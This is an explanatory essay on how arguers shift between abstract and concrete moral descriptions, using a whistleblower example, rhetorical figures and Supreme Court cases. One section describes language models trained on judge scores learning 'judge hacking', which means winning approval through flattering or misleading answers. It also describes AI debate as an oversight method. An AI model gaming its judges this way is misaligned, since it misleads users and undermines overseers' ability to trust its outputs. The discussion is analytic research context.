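# Persuasive AI and shifts between abstract and concrete moral framings

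## What does it mean to shift between abstract and concrete moral framings?

A speaker shifts between abstract and concrete moral framings when, partway through an argument about whether an act was right, they begin describing the act in more general or more specific terms. They may move from what one person did to a broad category such as lying or loyalty, or from a principle to a single case. People reason this way all the time, mostly without harm. But listeners may judge an act differently depending on how generally it is described, and a speaker who chooses the level of description can then gain an advantage that doesn't come from the facts. The topic belongs to the philosophy of action, rhetoric and the psychology of judgment. It bears on artificial intelligence because developers train AI systems to win the approval of judges, both human and AI.

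### Dana and the memo

Suppose Dana, an engineer at a car manufacturer, gives a journalist a confidential memo showing that the company falsified its brake tests. The newspaper prints the story and the company recalls the cars. Some months before, the brakes on one of the cars had failed and the crash had injured a child. Nobody disputes these facts, but two people are arguing over whether Dana did the right thing.

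Her critic might say, "Dana betrayed her employer's trust." This is an upward shift, from a particular act to a general category, and it serves as an accusation. The accusation is true, or nearly so, because Dana had agreed to keep such papers secret and knew she was breaking the agreement. But it leaves out the memo's contents. The critic could say the same of an engineer who sold brake designs to a rival for cash, and a listener who thinks of betrayal mainly through cases like that will feel the same disapproval toward Dana.

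Her defender can also describe the act more abstractly, by saying "Dana protected the public." Given the recall, that is true too. But this description leaves out the promise of secrecy and whether Dana had any other way to raise the alarm. It would also fit a safety inspector who fills in the proper form or a burglar who steals the memo from a locked office.

The downward shifts start from a principle. Say the defender has claimed that employees may disclose confidential papers when their conscience tells them to. The critic answers, "Then you must also approve of the clerk who leaked patients' records." If the clerk acted on conscience, the critic is right about that principle, and the defender has to approve of the clerk or give up the principle as stated. But the defender can still defend Dana's disclosure with a narrower principle, that employees may disclose evidence of a danger to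 life which their employer is hiding. This covers Dana but not the clerk. The critic has chosen a case that makes the broad principle look monstrous because it made strangers' illnesses public, and nothing similar happened in Dana's case.

A downward shift can also be used to justify an act. The critic says that employees ought to keep confidences, and the defender replies, "Think of the child hurt when the brakes failed." The child and the injury are real, but the crash came before the leak, so Dana's act did nothing for that child. The injury would also have been just as bad if Dana had gone to a journalist when a regulator was available. The defender has used the case to make the rule look heartless, without saying what the rule should be.

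Both sides can describe what Dana did more abstractly or more concretely without saying anything false. What Dana did stays the same, but the level of description changes, meaning how general the moral description is, from one particular act to a broad principle or category.

Philosophers of action explain why a single act has so many true descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* gives an example from Donald Davidson, in which someone flips a switch, turns on the light and alerts a burglar. On Davidson's view, these are three descriptions of one action. Joel Feinberg called the underlying pattern the "accordion effect" because an observer can stretch the description of an act to include its consequences or squeeze it down to a movement of the hand. "Dana protected the public" is broad because it includes the recall among the act's effects. "Dana betrayed her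 employer's trust" is broad because it groups the act with others of the same kind.

Davidson's example also matters for blame, because it shows that whether an act counts as intentional depends on how it is described. The person in the room intentionally flipped the switch and turned on the light, but alerted the burglar unintentionally. If the recall had led the company to close a factory, a critic could truthfully say that Dana put its workers out of a job, and a listener might well think she had set out to do so.

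### Four meanings of "abstract versus concrete"

The phrase "abstract versus concrete" covers at least four contrasts: generality, vividness, psychological distance and evaluative wording. People confuse them because they often occur together, but each can vary independently. Researchers who say they have tested "abstraction" have usually varied only one or two of them.

A change in the level of description is a change in how general the description is. Bolognesi (2025), in *Beyond concreteness*, calls this dimension specificity and defines it by a word's place in a hierarchy of categories: "animal" is more general than "dog", and "dog" is more general than "beagle". Concreteness, as psychologists usually use the term, is separate and depends on whether a word refers to something the senses can perceive. Abstract ideas also vary in specificity; restorative justice, for example, is more specific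 than justice. Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli (2020), in *On abstraction*, compared words on both scales and found all four combinations of high and low. Many of the highly specific, highly abstract words concerned human creations and social reality. This group probably includes much moral and legal vocabulary. "Dana breached a confidentiality clause" is far more specific than "Dana was disloyal", but it gives a listener no more to picture.

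Vividness is sensory and narrative detail. "Dana slid the creased memo across a café table" describes her act at about the same level of generality as "Dana gave a journalist the memo", but adds a scene. The plea to think of the injured child makes an appeal both less general and more vivid, so if it works, it is hard to know which change persuaded people.

In the benchmark *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote dilemmas about morality, medical triage, court cases and conflicting personal obligations, and gave them to language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. They separately varied which values the narration emphasized, the time horizon of the consequences, and the vividness of the wording (for instance, "hit censor, stopping it from spreading" in place of "censor the post"), while trying to keep the facts fixed. In the three small models of their main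 experiment, value-laden narration changed between 36 and 47 percent of decisions, while neutral paraphrases of the same passages changed 18 to 22 percent. Vivid wording changed no more decisions on average than paraphrase did. Pooling these results under "concreteness" would hide that difference. The benchmark did not vary generality, so a model's steadiness under vivid wording is no evidence that it would be steady when a speaker moves from a particular case, such as Dana's memo, to a general topic, such as the ethics of betrayal.

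Psychological distance is how far removed something seems from the person thinking about it. In *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*, Trope and Liberman (2010) explain that something can be distant from the self in the here and now by being remote in time, in space or socially, or by being hypothetical. Their theory proposes that people represent distant things more abstractly. If this were reliably true, an experimenter could ask people about a whistleblower next year rather than tomorrow and treat the result as evidence about the effect of abstraction.

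Psychological distance does not seem to reliably make people think more abstractly. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in 78 laboratories with 11,775 participants. Participants saw everyday activities and chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each, such as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house" for locking a door. In the original 1998 study, with 32 participants, people who imagined the activities a year away chose more abstract descriptions than people who imagined them tomorrow, by 0.92 standard deviations. In the new data the gap was 0.08, or about a third of one extra abstract choice out of 19. The gap was 0.04 for distance in space and 0.03 for low likelihood. Participants did notice the distances, since separate checks found large differences in how remote the events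 felt. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a presentation to the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, describes repeating 20 published studies with larger samples, of which 19 failed to replicate.

The result for social distance was odder and leads to the fourth contrast. Participants chose fewer abstract descriptions for a person unlike themselves than for a person like themselves, the reverse of what the theory predicts. A reviewer had suspected that the questionnaire's abstract options sounded more positive, and raters in a pretest scored them 0.67 to 0.75 standard deviations higher on positivity. For example, "securing the house" is more general than "putting a key in the lock", but it also sounds more worthwhile. When Calderon and colleagues took this difference into account, the reversed effect disappeared. The effect seems to have come largely from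 a preference for saying pleasant things about people like oneself, rather than a preference about abstraction.

Evaluative wording is the degree to which a description already contains a verdict. Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives "murder" and "betray" as examples. "Good" and "wrong" are thin by comparison, since they evaluate but describe hardly anything. A principle that uses a thick concept can have very little content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Experimental Moral Philosophy* reports Chandra Sripada's objection that "murder is wrong", a rule everyone seems to accept, is empty because "murder" already means a wrongful killing. "Betrayal is wrong" is nearly as empty. When Dana's critic gets everyone to agree to it, the real dispute, over whether her act was a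 betrayal, is still open.

Philosophers disagree about whether the condemnation could be taken out of the critic's description and the facts left in. R. M. Hare thought that for any thick word there could in principle be a neutral one with the same descriptive content. John McDowell argued that someone wholly outside the outlook behind a word like "chaste" could not predict which new cases its users would apply it to, so no neutral description would match it exactly. If McDowell is right, value-laden redescription (restating the same facts in words that favour one value over another) cannot be exactly reversed, and an experimenter who replaces "betrayed" with something neutral will always change the content slightly.

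The effect of a description's level of abstraction can still be roughly separated from the effect of its evaluative wording, and a rough separation is often enough. "Dana disclosed confidential information" is about as general as "Dana betrayed her employer's trust" but condemns her much less. If listeners turn against Dana only when they hear "betrayed", the evaluative word is the cause. If they turn against her when they hear either sentence, the level of description is the more likely cause. "Moral framing" is the wider term for any choice of words and emphasis that changes how people evaluate an act while the stated facts stay the same. A change of level is one kind of moral framing, and in live argument it seldom occurs without other kinds.

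### Language models, judges and debate

A language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a huge amount of writing, including many arguments about right and wrong, and then train it further toward the kinds of answers they want.

In much of the further training, the model writes answers, a judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. The judge may be a person or another language model. When it is a language model, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the weakness of training this way is that the model learns to exploit the judge's systematic errors. Judges tend to give too high a score to answers that flatter,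 brag or mislead the user. Winning approval through such errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking, and it can happen without anyone intending it. If a judge regularly scored "Dana protected the public" above a plain account of what she did and what she had promised, training would make sentences of that kind more common.

AI debate is a proposed way to help a judge who knows less than the system being judged. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a human or a weaker model decides who won, and the verdict becomes the training reward. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) explain in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that people may be unable to evaluate a very capable system's work unaided, but another capable system can point out the flaws to them. In the version that Kenton and colleagues trained, one debater proposes a solution, the other criticises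 it, and the judge votes eight times. If six votes go to the proposer, the proposer's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25, so each gains only what the other loses.

Kenton and colleagues list value judgments and trade-offs among the tasks that most need debate, because these have no answer key, but they ran their experiments on mathematics, which has one. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions involving value judgments from their safety argument, and assume that the human judgments it relies on reward correct answers reliably enough. In a mathematical debate, the critic can point to the line where the proof goes wrong, but two systems debating Dana's case might agree on every fact, leaving the judge to choose between true descriptions.

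Dana's four moves therefore raise three questions. Do language models make these moves, either because they imitate human writing or because training on approval rewards them? Can anyone measure a change in the level of description separately from the vividness and loaded words that tend to come with it? And does such a move lead a judge to a verdict that the same judge would have rejected if given a plain statement of the case?

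## Why are such shifts hard to answer?

Dana's critic could accuse her in three words: "That is theft." If she took the company's own paper copy of the memo, the word is true or close to it, and most listeners know at once how they feel about theft. Her defender, who thinks she did the right thing, now has to reply, and every obvious reply puts him at a disadvantage, even if he has the better case.

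### What each reply costs

Dana's defender will naturally want to deny that it was theft, but the paper belonged to the company and Dana took it without permission. The critic only has to point this out to make the defender look like someone who denies plain facts. The denial also shifts the argument from whether Dana did right to what "theft" means, an argument the critic will probably win. If Dana had photographed the memo and left the original in its drawer, the denial would be stronger, though many listeners would still consider it a quibble.

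The defender could instead accept the label and say, "Yes, it was theft, and she was right to do it." This is a respectable position, since few people think theft is wrong in every possible case, but it hurts the defender's case in front of an audience. The critic can answer that the defence has been reduced to praising theft, and a listener who remembers only one sentence may well remember that one. *Revisiting Non-centrality*, an essay on arguments of this kind, describes the same problem when someone objects to a statue of Martin Luther King because he was a criminal, which is technically true because some of his protests broke the law. People tend to reply that he was no criminal. The sounder reply is that he was the good kind of criminal, but anyone who says this looks silly.

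The remaining option is to draw a distinction: "She took a document that belonged to the company, but she made no money from it, the company had no right to hide what was in it, and people were driving those cars." This is the best reply, but it takes 33 words to answer three. It also opens with a concession, and each later clause gives the critic a new claim to attack, for instance by asking why she didn't go to a regulator. People who respond to a simple accusation with qualifications also tend to sound evasive.

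The defender needs a long, qualified answer because he must say what is usually wrong with theft, then show that Dana's act lacked it and wasn't wrong for some other reason. The critic needs only one short, true sentence, because listeners already have a picture of a thief, perhaps a burglar with someone's jewellery, and supply the reasons themselves. The defender's disadvantage is greatest when time is short or the audience is impatient, and much of it should disappear in an unhurried written exchange.

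The defender has two shorter replies. He can ask, "What is wrong with theft that was also wrong here?" This makes the critic explain, but it also gives the critic the next turn, and it fails if the moderator calls time. Or he can answer with a label of his own, such as "She protected the public." Now the critic needs the long reply, about the promise Dana made and the other ways she could have raised the alarm. The advantage therefore goes to whoever applies a label, whether to accuse or to excuse. If both speakers know this, they may just trade labels, which leaves the judge with two true sentences and no help in weighing them.

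Downward shifts leave the other side with much the same choices. When the critic brings up the clerk who leaked patients' records, the defender can falsely deny that his principle covers the clerk, approve of what the clerk did, which is appalling, or narrow the principle and look like someone inventing exceptions to save a losing case. The critic is no better off when the defender mentions the injured child, because the correct answer, that the crash happened before the leak, sounds cold.

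This explanation rests on reasoning about what each reply commits a speaker to. Writers who have analysed such moves, from Roman teachers of rhetoric to bloggers, also argue from examples and did not measure how harshly audiences judge a slow answer.

### Renaming vices and redefining words

Renaissance rhetoricians had a word, paradiastole, for passing off a vice as a virtue. According to the historian Quentin Skinner's *Paradiastole* (2007), the earliest English handbooks to define it are Henry Peacham's of 1577 and George Puttenham's of 1589. Peacham described it as excusing our own vices, or those of people we defend, by calling them virtues. Puttenham contrasted it with meiosis, which for him included belittling something out of spite. By their definitions, "Dana protected the public" is paradiastole if what she did was a wrongful breach of trust, and "Dana betrayed her employer's trust"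 is closer to meiosis.

Other writers use "paradiastole" for both directions. The London Review of Books' review of Skinner's *Reason and Rhetoric in the Philosophy of Hobbes* gives the example of an orator who calls any king he argues against a "tyrant" and any liberty he disapproves of "licence". Thomas Hobbes wanted political science to use one word for all monarchs and one for all absence of restraint, whatever anyone thought of them.

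Paradiastole explains the approval in "protected" and the condemnation in "betrayed", but it has little to do with generality. Burton's *paradiastole*, an entry in an online guide to rhetoric, gives the example of calling a proud man confident. "Proud" and "confident" are about equally general, so the speaker changes the judgment but not the level of description. Hobbes's remedy, a rule requiring neutral words, would take the condemnation out of "betrayed", but the critic could still speak in general terms and leave out the falsified brake tests.

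In ancient rhetoric, paradiastole meant something closer to the remedy. Rutilius Lupus, writing in the early first century AD, defined it as separating things that seem to have the same sense and showing how far they differ. His example comes from the Greek orator Hyperides, who tells an opponent that craftiness won't earn him the name of wisdom, nor recklessness the name of courage. Quintilian translated the Greek term into Latin as *distinctio*. Elsewhere, he discussed calling a miser thrifty or a foolhardy man brave, and thought a good man would do this only when the public interest led him to. The newer meaning seems to date from 1493, when Antonio Mancinelli's handbook repeated Quintilian's examples but left out his definition.

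For some fourteen centuries, paradiastole was a name for the slow reply that Dana's defender needs. But a speaker can draw a distinction and still be wrong. "You are crafty, not wise" and "I am wise, not crafty" rely on the same distinction, and a listener cannot tell from their form which is true. Rutilius remarked that the figure is more impressive when the speaker adds a reason. He gave one that a listener can check when he told a greedy man to stop calling himself frugal, because a frugal person makes do with what is sufficient and a greedy one needs more the more he has.

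Augustine gave a more general reason in discussing the Roman conspirator Catiline, whose followers thought him brave. Augustine held that nobody can have one virtue without the others. Catiline was not prudent, temperate or just, so what looked like courage was only hardness. Applying this to Dana means asking whether she was careful and fair as well as brave, for example whether she had tried to warn anyone inside the company. These are good questions, but answering them makes an already slow reply even slower.

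A speaker can also keep a familiar word but give it a new descriptive meaning, while its emotional force stays roughly the same. The philosopher Charles Stevenson called this persuasive definition in 1938. In his example, which CNRS's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* retells, two people discuss a friend. One lists the gaps in the friend's education and conversation and concludes that he lacks culture. The other points to his imagination, sensitivity and originality and concludes that he has far deeper culture than many others. Both use "culture" as praise, but they apply it to different qualities.

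Dana's defender would be doing this if he said, "Real loyalty means loyalty to the people who drive the cars." The critic would be doing it if he widened "theft" to cover a photograph of the memo. But "betrayed her employer's trust" and "protected the public" both describe Dana's act in the ordinary sense of the words. So Stevenson's analysis covers an upward shift only when the speaker has to stretch a category to fit the act. The harder cases need no stretching, and the defender can't answer them by appealing to what the words ordinarily mean.

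In *Persuasive Definition*, Aberdein (1997) calls persuasive definition "much easier to make than to rebut", but he also points out that some persuasive definitions are perfectly acceptable. One of his examples is a remark attributed to Gandhi, which defines victory as leaving the defeated with no hatred for the victor. He also thinks that "pro-choice" and "pro-life" are unlikely to mislead anyone, even if they strain the words a little. He worries that if people accused of persuasive definition have no satisfactory defence, anyone can use the charge to discredit a reasonable argument. A charge that people can make against any argument is also uninformative. He therefore proposes a test for telling fair redefinitions from unfair ones.

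### Retreating to a safer claim

Sometimes a speaker changes the level of description more than once. Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, named one such pattern the motte-and-bailey doctrine, after a medieval castle. The bailey is pleasant land that is hard to defend, and the motte is a dank stone tower where the inhabitants retreat when attackers press them hard. In the doctrine, the bailey is a bold claim that its supporters want to make, and the motte is a modest one that they can defend. They retreat to the modest claim under criticism and return to the bold one when the critic has gone.

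Shackel was criticizing postmodernist philosophers. One of his examples is Stanley Fish's reply to the charge that sociologists of science deny that an external world exists. Fish wrote that of course the world is real, and that people socially construct only the vocabularies they use to describe it. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped popularize Shackel's term, illustrates the modest claim in Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014). People from different cultures may see the same bluish-green as either blue or green. Hardly anyone would dispute that, and it doesn't support the idea that there is no real world.

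Dana's critic might say, "Dana is a traitor." When her defender objects, the critic says, "I only mean that she broke a clause in her contract." Later, when the defender has left, he says that nobody should employ a traitor. He has moved from a broad category to a particular breach and back again. To expose this, the defender has to remind listeners of three remarks made at different times and show that the evidence for one doesn't support the others. Shackel's analysis covers the critic's return to the broad category, but as part of a sequence. The analysis doesn't require a change in level of abstraction, since a speaker can make a claim bolder or more modest without making it more or less general.

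Shackel's claim that diagnosing a motte-and-bailey doctrine is "invariably fatal" to it seems too strong for ordinary arguments. After hearing about the clerk, Dana's defender may exchange his broad principle for the narrower one about hidden dangers to life. This looks just like a retreat to the motte, but it may also be an honest response to a good counterexample. We can tell the difference only later, if he returns to the broad principle the next time he likes a leaker. An accuser can also invent the bailey by pretending that someone who has only defended the modest claim secretly holds the bold one.

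### When the typical case stands in for the actual one

The critic's "That is theft" is best described as an example of what Alexander called the noncentral fallacy, or "the worst argument in the world". The speaker notes that something belongs to a category whose typical member provokes a certain feeling, and concludes that people should feel the same about this atypical member. King was a criminal, but the typical criminal is a thief or a drug dealer. Similarly, Dana may be a thief, but the typical thief takes things for himself.

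This analysis explains why the accusation can be true and still mislead, which the idea of persuasive definition does not explain. It also applies to praise. Saying "Dana protected the public" may win her the approval listeners would give a safety inspector.

It has less to offer on the downward shifts. When the critic mentions the clerk, he is choosing which case will represent a principle, not relabelling Dana's act. A reader's comment on *Defending the non-central fallacy*, a 2021 essay, came closer to describing this. It distinguished arguments over where a category ends from the trick of bringing in remote examples and neglecting closer ones. The clerk is a remote example. An engineer who leaked a report on faulty airbags would be a closer one, and would help the critic much less. The child hurt by the brakes is a different problem, since none of these analyses explains why a real injury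 that Dana's act could not have prevented should sway anyone.

*Defending the non-central fallacy* argues that Alexander's description is a caricature. On its account, people who say "X is theft" usually mean that X has the feature that makes theft wrong, and others have missed this out of habit. Suppose someone calls animal farming cruelty. It would be a poor answer to say that cruelty typically means torture or child abuse, because the speaker was using "cruelty" as shorthand for an argument. They can reply that torture and child abuse are wrong because they involve involuntary suffering, and that farming involves it too.

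The essay's main example is the libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer's defense of the claim that taxation is theft. Huemer imagines running a charity for the poor and collecting donations at gunpoint. People would call this theft, even though the money feeds the poor. He argues that a government does the same when it takes money under threat of imprisonment. But he doesn't conclude that all taxation is wrong, since a person may steal bread to survive and a government may tax to prevent the breakdown of social order. He thinks that if taxation is theft, it needs a stronger justification, so if it would be wrong to steal to pay for an art museum, it is also wrong to tax for one.

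If this is what Dana's critic means, he has a real argument. He is saying that an employee who takes the firm's papers needs a very good reason, and the defender can agree and cite the falsified brake tests as that reason. Accepting the label then hurts the defender's case much less than it did in front of the impatient audience.

Readers of the essay objected that the category adds nothing once people start to argue about a hard case. One asked how the two things are similar and why the similarity matters, and thought that any good answer could stand as an argument without the category. Another pointed out that supporters and opponents of capital punishment can agree on every similarity and difference between an execution and a murder, such as that both are intentional killings but an institution decides on the execution. Each side just wants the word "murder" to be defined by the features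 that favour its own policy.

These objections seem right about disputes like Dana's, where the facts are already known. A listener who hears only that somebody committed theft has some reason to think they did wrong, because most thefts are wrong. Once the listener knows what Dana took, why she took it and what happened next, calling it theft adds no further evidence. A critic can still use the word to point to something the listener has overlooked, such as the company's right to decide who sees its papers, but then has to say what that is.

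The opposite error is to excuse an act because it is an atypical member of a bad category. *Defending the non-central fallacy* describes an imaginary tribe that throws people into lava after every solar eclipse. When anthropologists call this ritual sacrifice, the chief accuses them of the noncentral fallacy. He says that unjust sacrifice is what other tribes do for false gods, whereas his gods are real. The chief has found a difference, but not one that would excuse the killing. Dana's defender could make the same mistake by saying that she is nothing like an ordinary thief because she is a respected engineer with a spotless record. These facts make her atypical but, unlike her reason for taking the memo, have no bearing on whether she should have taken it.

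An unusual case can also be used to excuse a typical one. Someone might argue that because Dana was right to break a confidence, the engineer who sold brake designs to a rival can't have done anything very bad. This error, like the noncentral fallacy, is possible because members of a category can differ in ways that matter morally. Listeners who have learned to distrust only unfair accusations will miss excuses of this kind.

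### Why naming the fallacy does not settle the dispute

Dana's defender might reply, "That's the noncentral fallacy." This is as short as the accusation, but it has the same defect, because it puts a particular argument in a category with a bad reputation. The critic can deny the label, accept it and defend the argument anyway, or explain at length why this instance is different. A reader of *Revisiting Non-centrality* asked, apparently half in jest, whether Alexander was committing the noncentral fallacy by calling it a fallacy. The question has some merit, because a textbook fallacy is a bad inference whatever the subject, whereas "this is theft, so it was probably wrong" is often a decent guess.

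Some of these names were meant to end arguments. Shackel introduces his as additions to "a vocabulary of dismissal". Dismissal may save effort against an opponent who repeats the same manoeuvre for years. But when two people disagree about which features of an act matter, it dismisses the question they need to discuss. *Revisiting Non-centrality* makes this complaint about the word "fallacy", calling it too black and white because people differ over which cases are typical.

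The essay recommends listing how a case is typical of its category and how it isn't, and marking disputed entries as arguable. In its examples, King resembles a typical criminal in that he broke the law, but differs in his arguably unselfish motives and his arguable challenge to unjust laws. Taxation resembles theft in that it takes money without consent, but the differences include its acceptance by most of the population. According to the essay, such lists probably won't change many minds about the category, but they should show the two sides, and anyone listening, where the disagreement lies.

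The likenesses between Dana's act and theft would include that she took something that belonged to someone else and did it in secret. The differences would include that she gained no money and that the company was using its secrecy to hide a danger. Whether she had another way to raise the alarm would be listed as arguable. Her critic may think this decides the case, while her defender may think it hardly matters when people are driving cars with bad brakes. Using the labels "theft" and "noncentral fallacy" would not have revealed this disagreement.

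## When is moving between principle and case fair argument?

A moderator could prevent such tricks by making Dana's critic and her defender each choose a level of description at the start and keep to it, but this would also stop the argument. If the two could talk only about what Dana did, neither could give a reason for his verdict, because "she had promised to keep it secret" counts against her only if breaking a promise also counts against other people. If they could talk only about principles, they might agree that promises and public safety both matter without learning which matters more in her case.

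### Testing principles against cases

Philosophers move between principles and cases deliberately, in a method they call reflective equilibrium. The name comes from John Rawls, who applied the method to morality in 1971. Encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that he was developing an idea of Nelson Goodman's. Goodman had asked what justifies a rule of logic, and answered that we change a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to change.

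The moral version begins with considered judgments, which people make when they know the facts, are calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. People then look for principles that account for these judgments. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, even one about a striking case, they may revise either one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the starting judgments can be particular or general, and Rawls regarded even the firmest as "provisional fixed points".

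Dana's defender has already had to narrow his principle from acts of conscience to hidden dangers to life, because of the clerk who leaked patients' records. That counterexample was a downward shift and a fair objection to the broad principle. It becomes unfair only if the critic then treats it as an objection to Dana.

Appeals to consistency begin with an upward shift, from a case to a principle. Suppose the critic once praised a nurse who told a newspaper that her hospital was hiding deaths from dirty equipment. The defender can say, "You thought she was right because people were in danger and her employer was hiding it. The same goes for Dana." He has drawn a principle from the nurse's case and applied it to Dana's. The critic can now change his mind about either case or find a difference that matters, perhaps that the nurse had complained to a regulator first. Whichever he does, both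 men will know more about what the critic thinks.

Narrowing a principle can also be a dodge. Tribe and Dorf (1990), in *Levels of Generality in the Definition of Rights*, borrow a way to tell a dodge from a fair revision from Imre Lakatos, who studied how mathematicians respond to counterexamples. Their example is the theorem that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. Someone objects by drawing a triangle on a globe, with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator. The two angles at the equator already add up to 180 degrees, so the total is higher. A mathematician could protest that this isn't a triangle, which Lakatos called monster-barring. Or she could say that the theorem holds except on spheres, which he called exception-barring, but then she still doesn't know what was wrong with her proof or whether there are more exceptions. A better response is to find the step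 that failed, in this case Euclid's parallel postulate, and restate the theorem for surfaces where that step holds.

Dana's defender would be barring a monster if he said that nobody who leaks patients' records can really be acting on conscience. He would be barring an exception if he said that employees may follow their conscience except about medical records. To do better, he has to ask why conscience seemed to justify disclosure in the first place. If he realizes that he had been thinking all along of employees who knew about a hidden danger, the narrower principle follows from his reason for the broad one, and he can apply it to cases nobody has mentioned yet. He could also say that the clerk was right, and so deny that the case is a counterexample. Tribe and Dorf point out that people arguing about rights can do this, while a mathematician can't insist that the angles of a triangle on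 a globe add up to 180 degrees.

One weakness of reflective equilibrium is that the judgments people start from may already depend on wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and framing of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Defenders of the method reply that people can correct for such effects once they know about them. That seems right in principle, but someone who has only heard Dana described as a traitor may not know that there is anything to correct.

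### Judges who argue about the right level

American constitutional law is a good place to study how people choose levels of description, because judges have to publish their reasons and their colleagues publish objections. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deprive anyone of liberty without due process of law. The Supreme Court has long taken this to cover some liberties that the Constitution doesn't name. If the Court considers one of them fundamental, a state needs a compelling reason to restrict it.

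Judges assess a new claim partly by comparing it with rights that the Supreme Court has already recognized, so a lot depends on how they describe those rights. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the Court struck down a ban on contraceptives as applied to married couples. The decision has little bearing on abortion if the couples' right was to use contraception, but it may have a great deal if their right was to make decisions about having children.

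The justices of the U.S. Supreme Court argued about this openly in *Michael H. v. Gerald D.* (1989). Carole D. was married to Gerald when she gave birth to a daughter, Victoria, but blood tests showed a 98.07 percent probability that the father was Michael, a neighbour with whom Carole had had an affair. Michael had lived with mother and child for some months and treated Victoria as his daughter. But California law presumed that a wife's child was her husband's, and only the husband or wife could challenge this. The state courts therefore refused to recognize Michael as the father or let him visit Victoria, and the Supreme Court upheld their decision.

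Justice Antonin Scalia asked whether American society had traditionally protected the natural father of a child whose mother was married to another man, and concluded that it had not. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, asked whether it had traditionally protected parenthood, and thought the answer was indisputably yes. In footnote 6, Scalia asked why Brennan had stopped at parenthood instead of going on to "family relationships" or even "emotional attachments in general". Scalia's own rule was to use the most specific tradition that either protected the claimed right or denied it protection.

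Brennan replied that this rule would have reversed many earlier decisions. Nobody could have shown a specific tradition of protecting contraceptive use by unmarried or even married couples, yet the Court had protected both. Only Chief Justice William Rehnquist joined the footnote. Justices Sandra Day O'Connor and Anthony Kennedy agreed with the rest of Scalia's opinion but refused to commit to a single method, because the Court had sometimes described traditions more generally.

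The case for Scalia's rule is stronger than this vote suggests. He argued that general traditions are so vague that judges can dictate society's views while claiming to discover them, and he challenged Brennan to name another way of choosing a level of generality. Cook (1991), in *Footnote 6*, called the footnote perhaps the most comprehensive attempt to define the limits of this area of law. The best later defence is that broad descriptions cover too much. Safranek and Safranek (2007), in *Finding Rights Specifically*, ask whether the right to control one's intimate associations, which Tribe and Dorf favoured, includes abusing a spouse or taking heroin with a partner. If it doesn't, some further principle must exclude these acts, and that principle decides which acts are protected. "Dana protected the public" has the same fault, since it fits the burglar with the stolen memo equally well.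 Anyone who has to say that she broke a written promise in order to expose falsified brake tests has at least stated the main facts.

But "the most specific level" doesn't identify a single description. Tribe and Dorf point out that Scalia had already left out some facts. A more specific question would have concerned a father whose affair with the mother was long-standing and who had played a large part in the child's early life. Probably no tradition covers exactly that case, so a judge has to leave out some facts. Scalia left out the father's relationship with his daughter and kept the adultery, while Brennan did the reverse. Neither description is simply more specific than the other, just as "an engineer who broke a promise of secrecy" is not simply more specific than "an engineer who exposed falsified tests". To choose between them, a judge has to decide which fact matters more, which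 is the value judgment Scalia's rule was supposed to avoid.

Specific descriptions can also prejudge a case. Elsewhere in his opinion, Scalia objected to considering Michael's relationship with Victoria apart from its effect on the marriage. He compared this to asking whether people have a right to fire a gun in a case where the bullet hit someone. The comparison is a good one, since effects on other people matter. But Tribe and Dorf answer that if judges build the state's objection into the description of the right, they reject the right before weighing it. For example, freedom to criticize officials becomes a "right" to libel them. Judges should consider the libel when deciding whether to limit the freedom, not when describing it.

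### The same conduct under two descriptions

In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), the US Supreme Court upheld a Georgia law against sodomy, defined as oral or anal sex. Justice Byron White wrote for the majority that the issue was whether the Constitution gave homosexuals a fundamental right to engage in sodomy. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote in dissent that the case was about "the right to be let alone". The choice of framing nearly decides the case, because few people in 1986 could have found a tradition of protecting the first right, while the second, taken literally, would forbid almost any law.

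Tribe and Dorf think both sides went on to describe the earlier cases more reasonably. The majority took them to protect decisions about family, marriage and procreation, while the dissent took them to protect control over one's intimate associations. Only the dissent's version covered Michael Hardwick, the man challenging the law. But the majority's version would protect some people the dissent's would not, such as a woman who wants to use a sperm bank, because she is making a decision about procreation without any intimate association.

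White's wording was narrower than the Georgia law, which banned these acts for everyone, including married couples. He had added a detail to the claim that made it easier to reject. Tribe (2004), in *Lawrence v. Texas*, adds that the court record didn't mention the sex of Hardwick's partner. Tribe had argued Hardwick's case and lost, so he isn't neutral, but the text of the Georgia law supports him on the main point.

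In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), the Court overruled *Bowers* and struck down a Texas law against same-sex sexual conduct. The majority described the claim as one about liberty and criticized how the *Bowers* Court had framed the question. The dissenters still wrote of "homosexual sodomy". Safranek and Safranek observe that only the outcome had changed since 1986, as the two descriptions closely resembled those used then.

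These opinions show skilled arguers choosing levels of abstraction that suit their conclusions, but not that the descriptions changed anyone's mind. White may have reached his verdict first and worded the question to match. Testing whether wording changes verdicts would require giving similar judges the same case described at different levels, which no court does.

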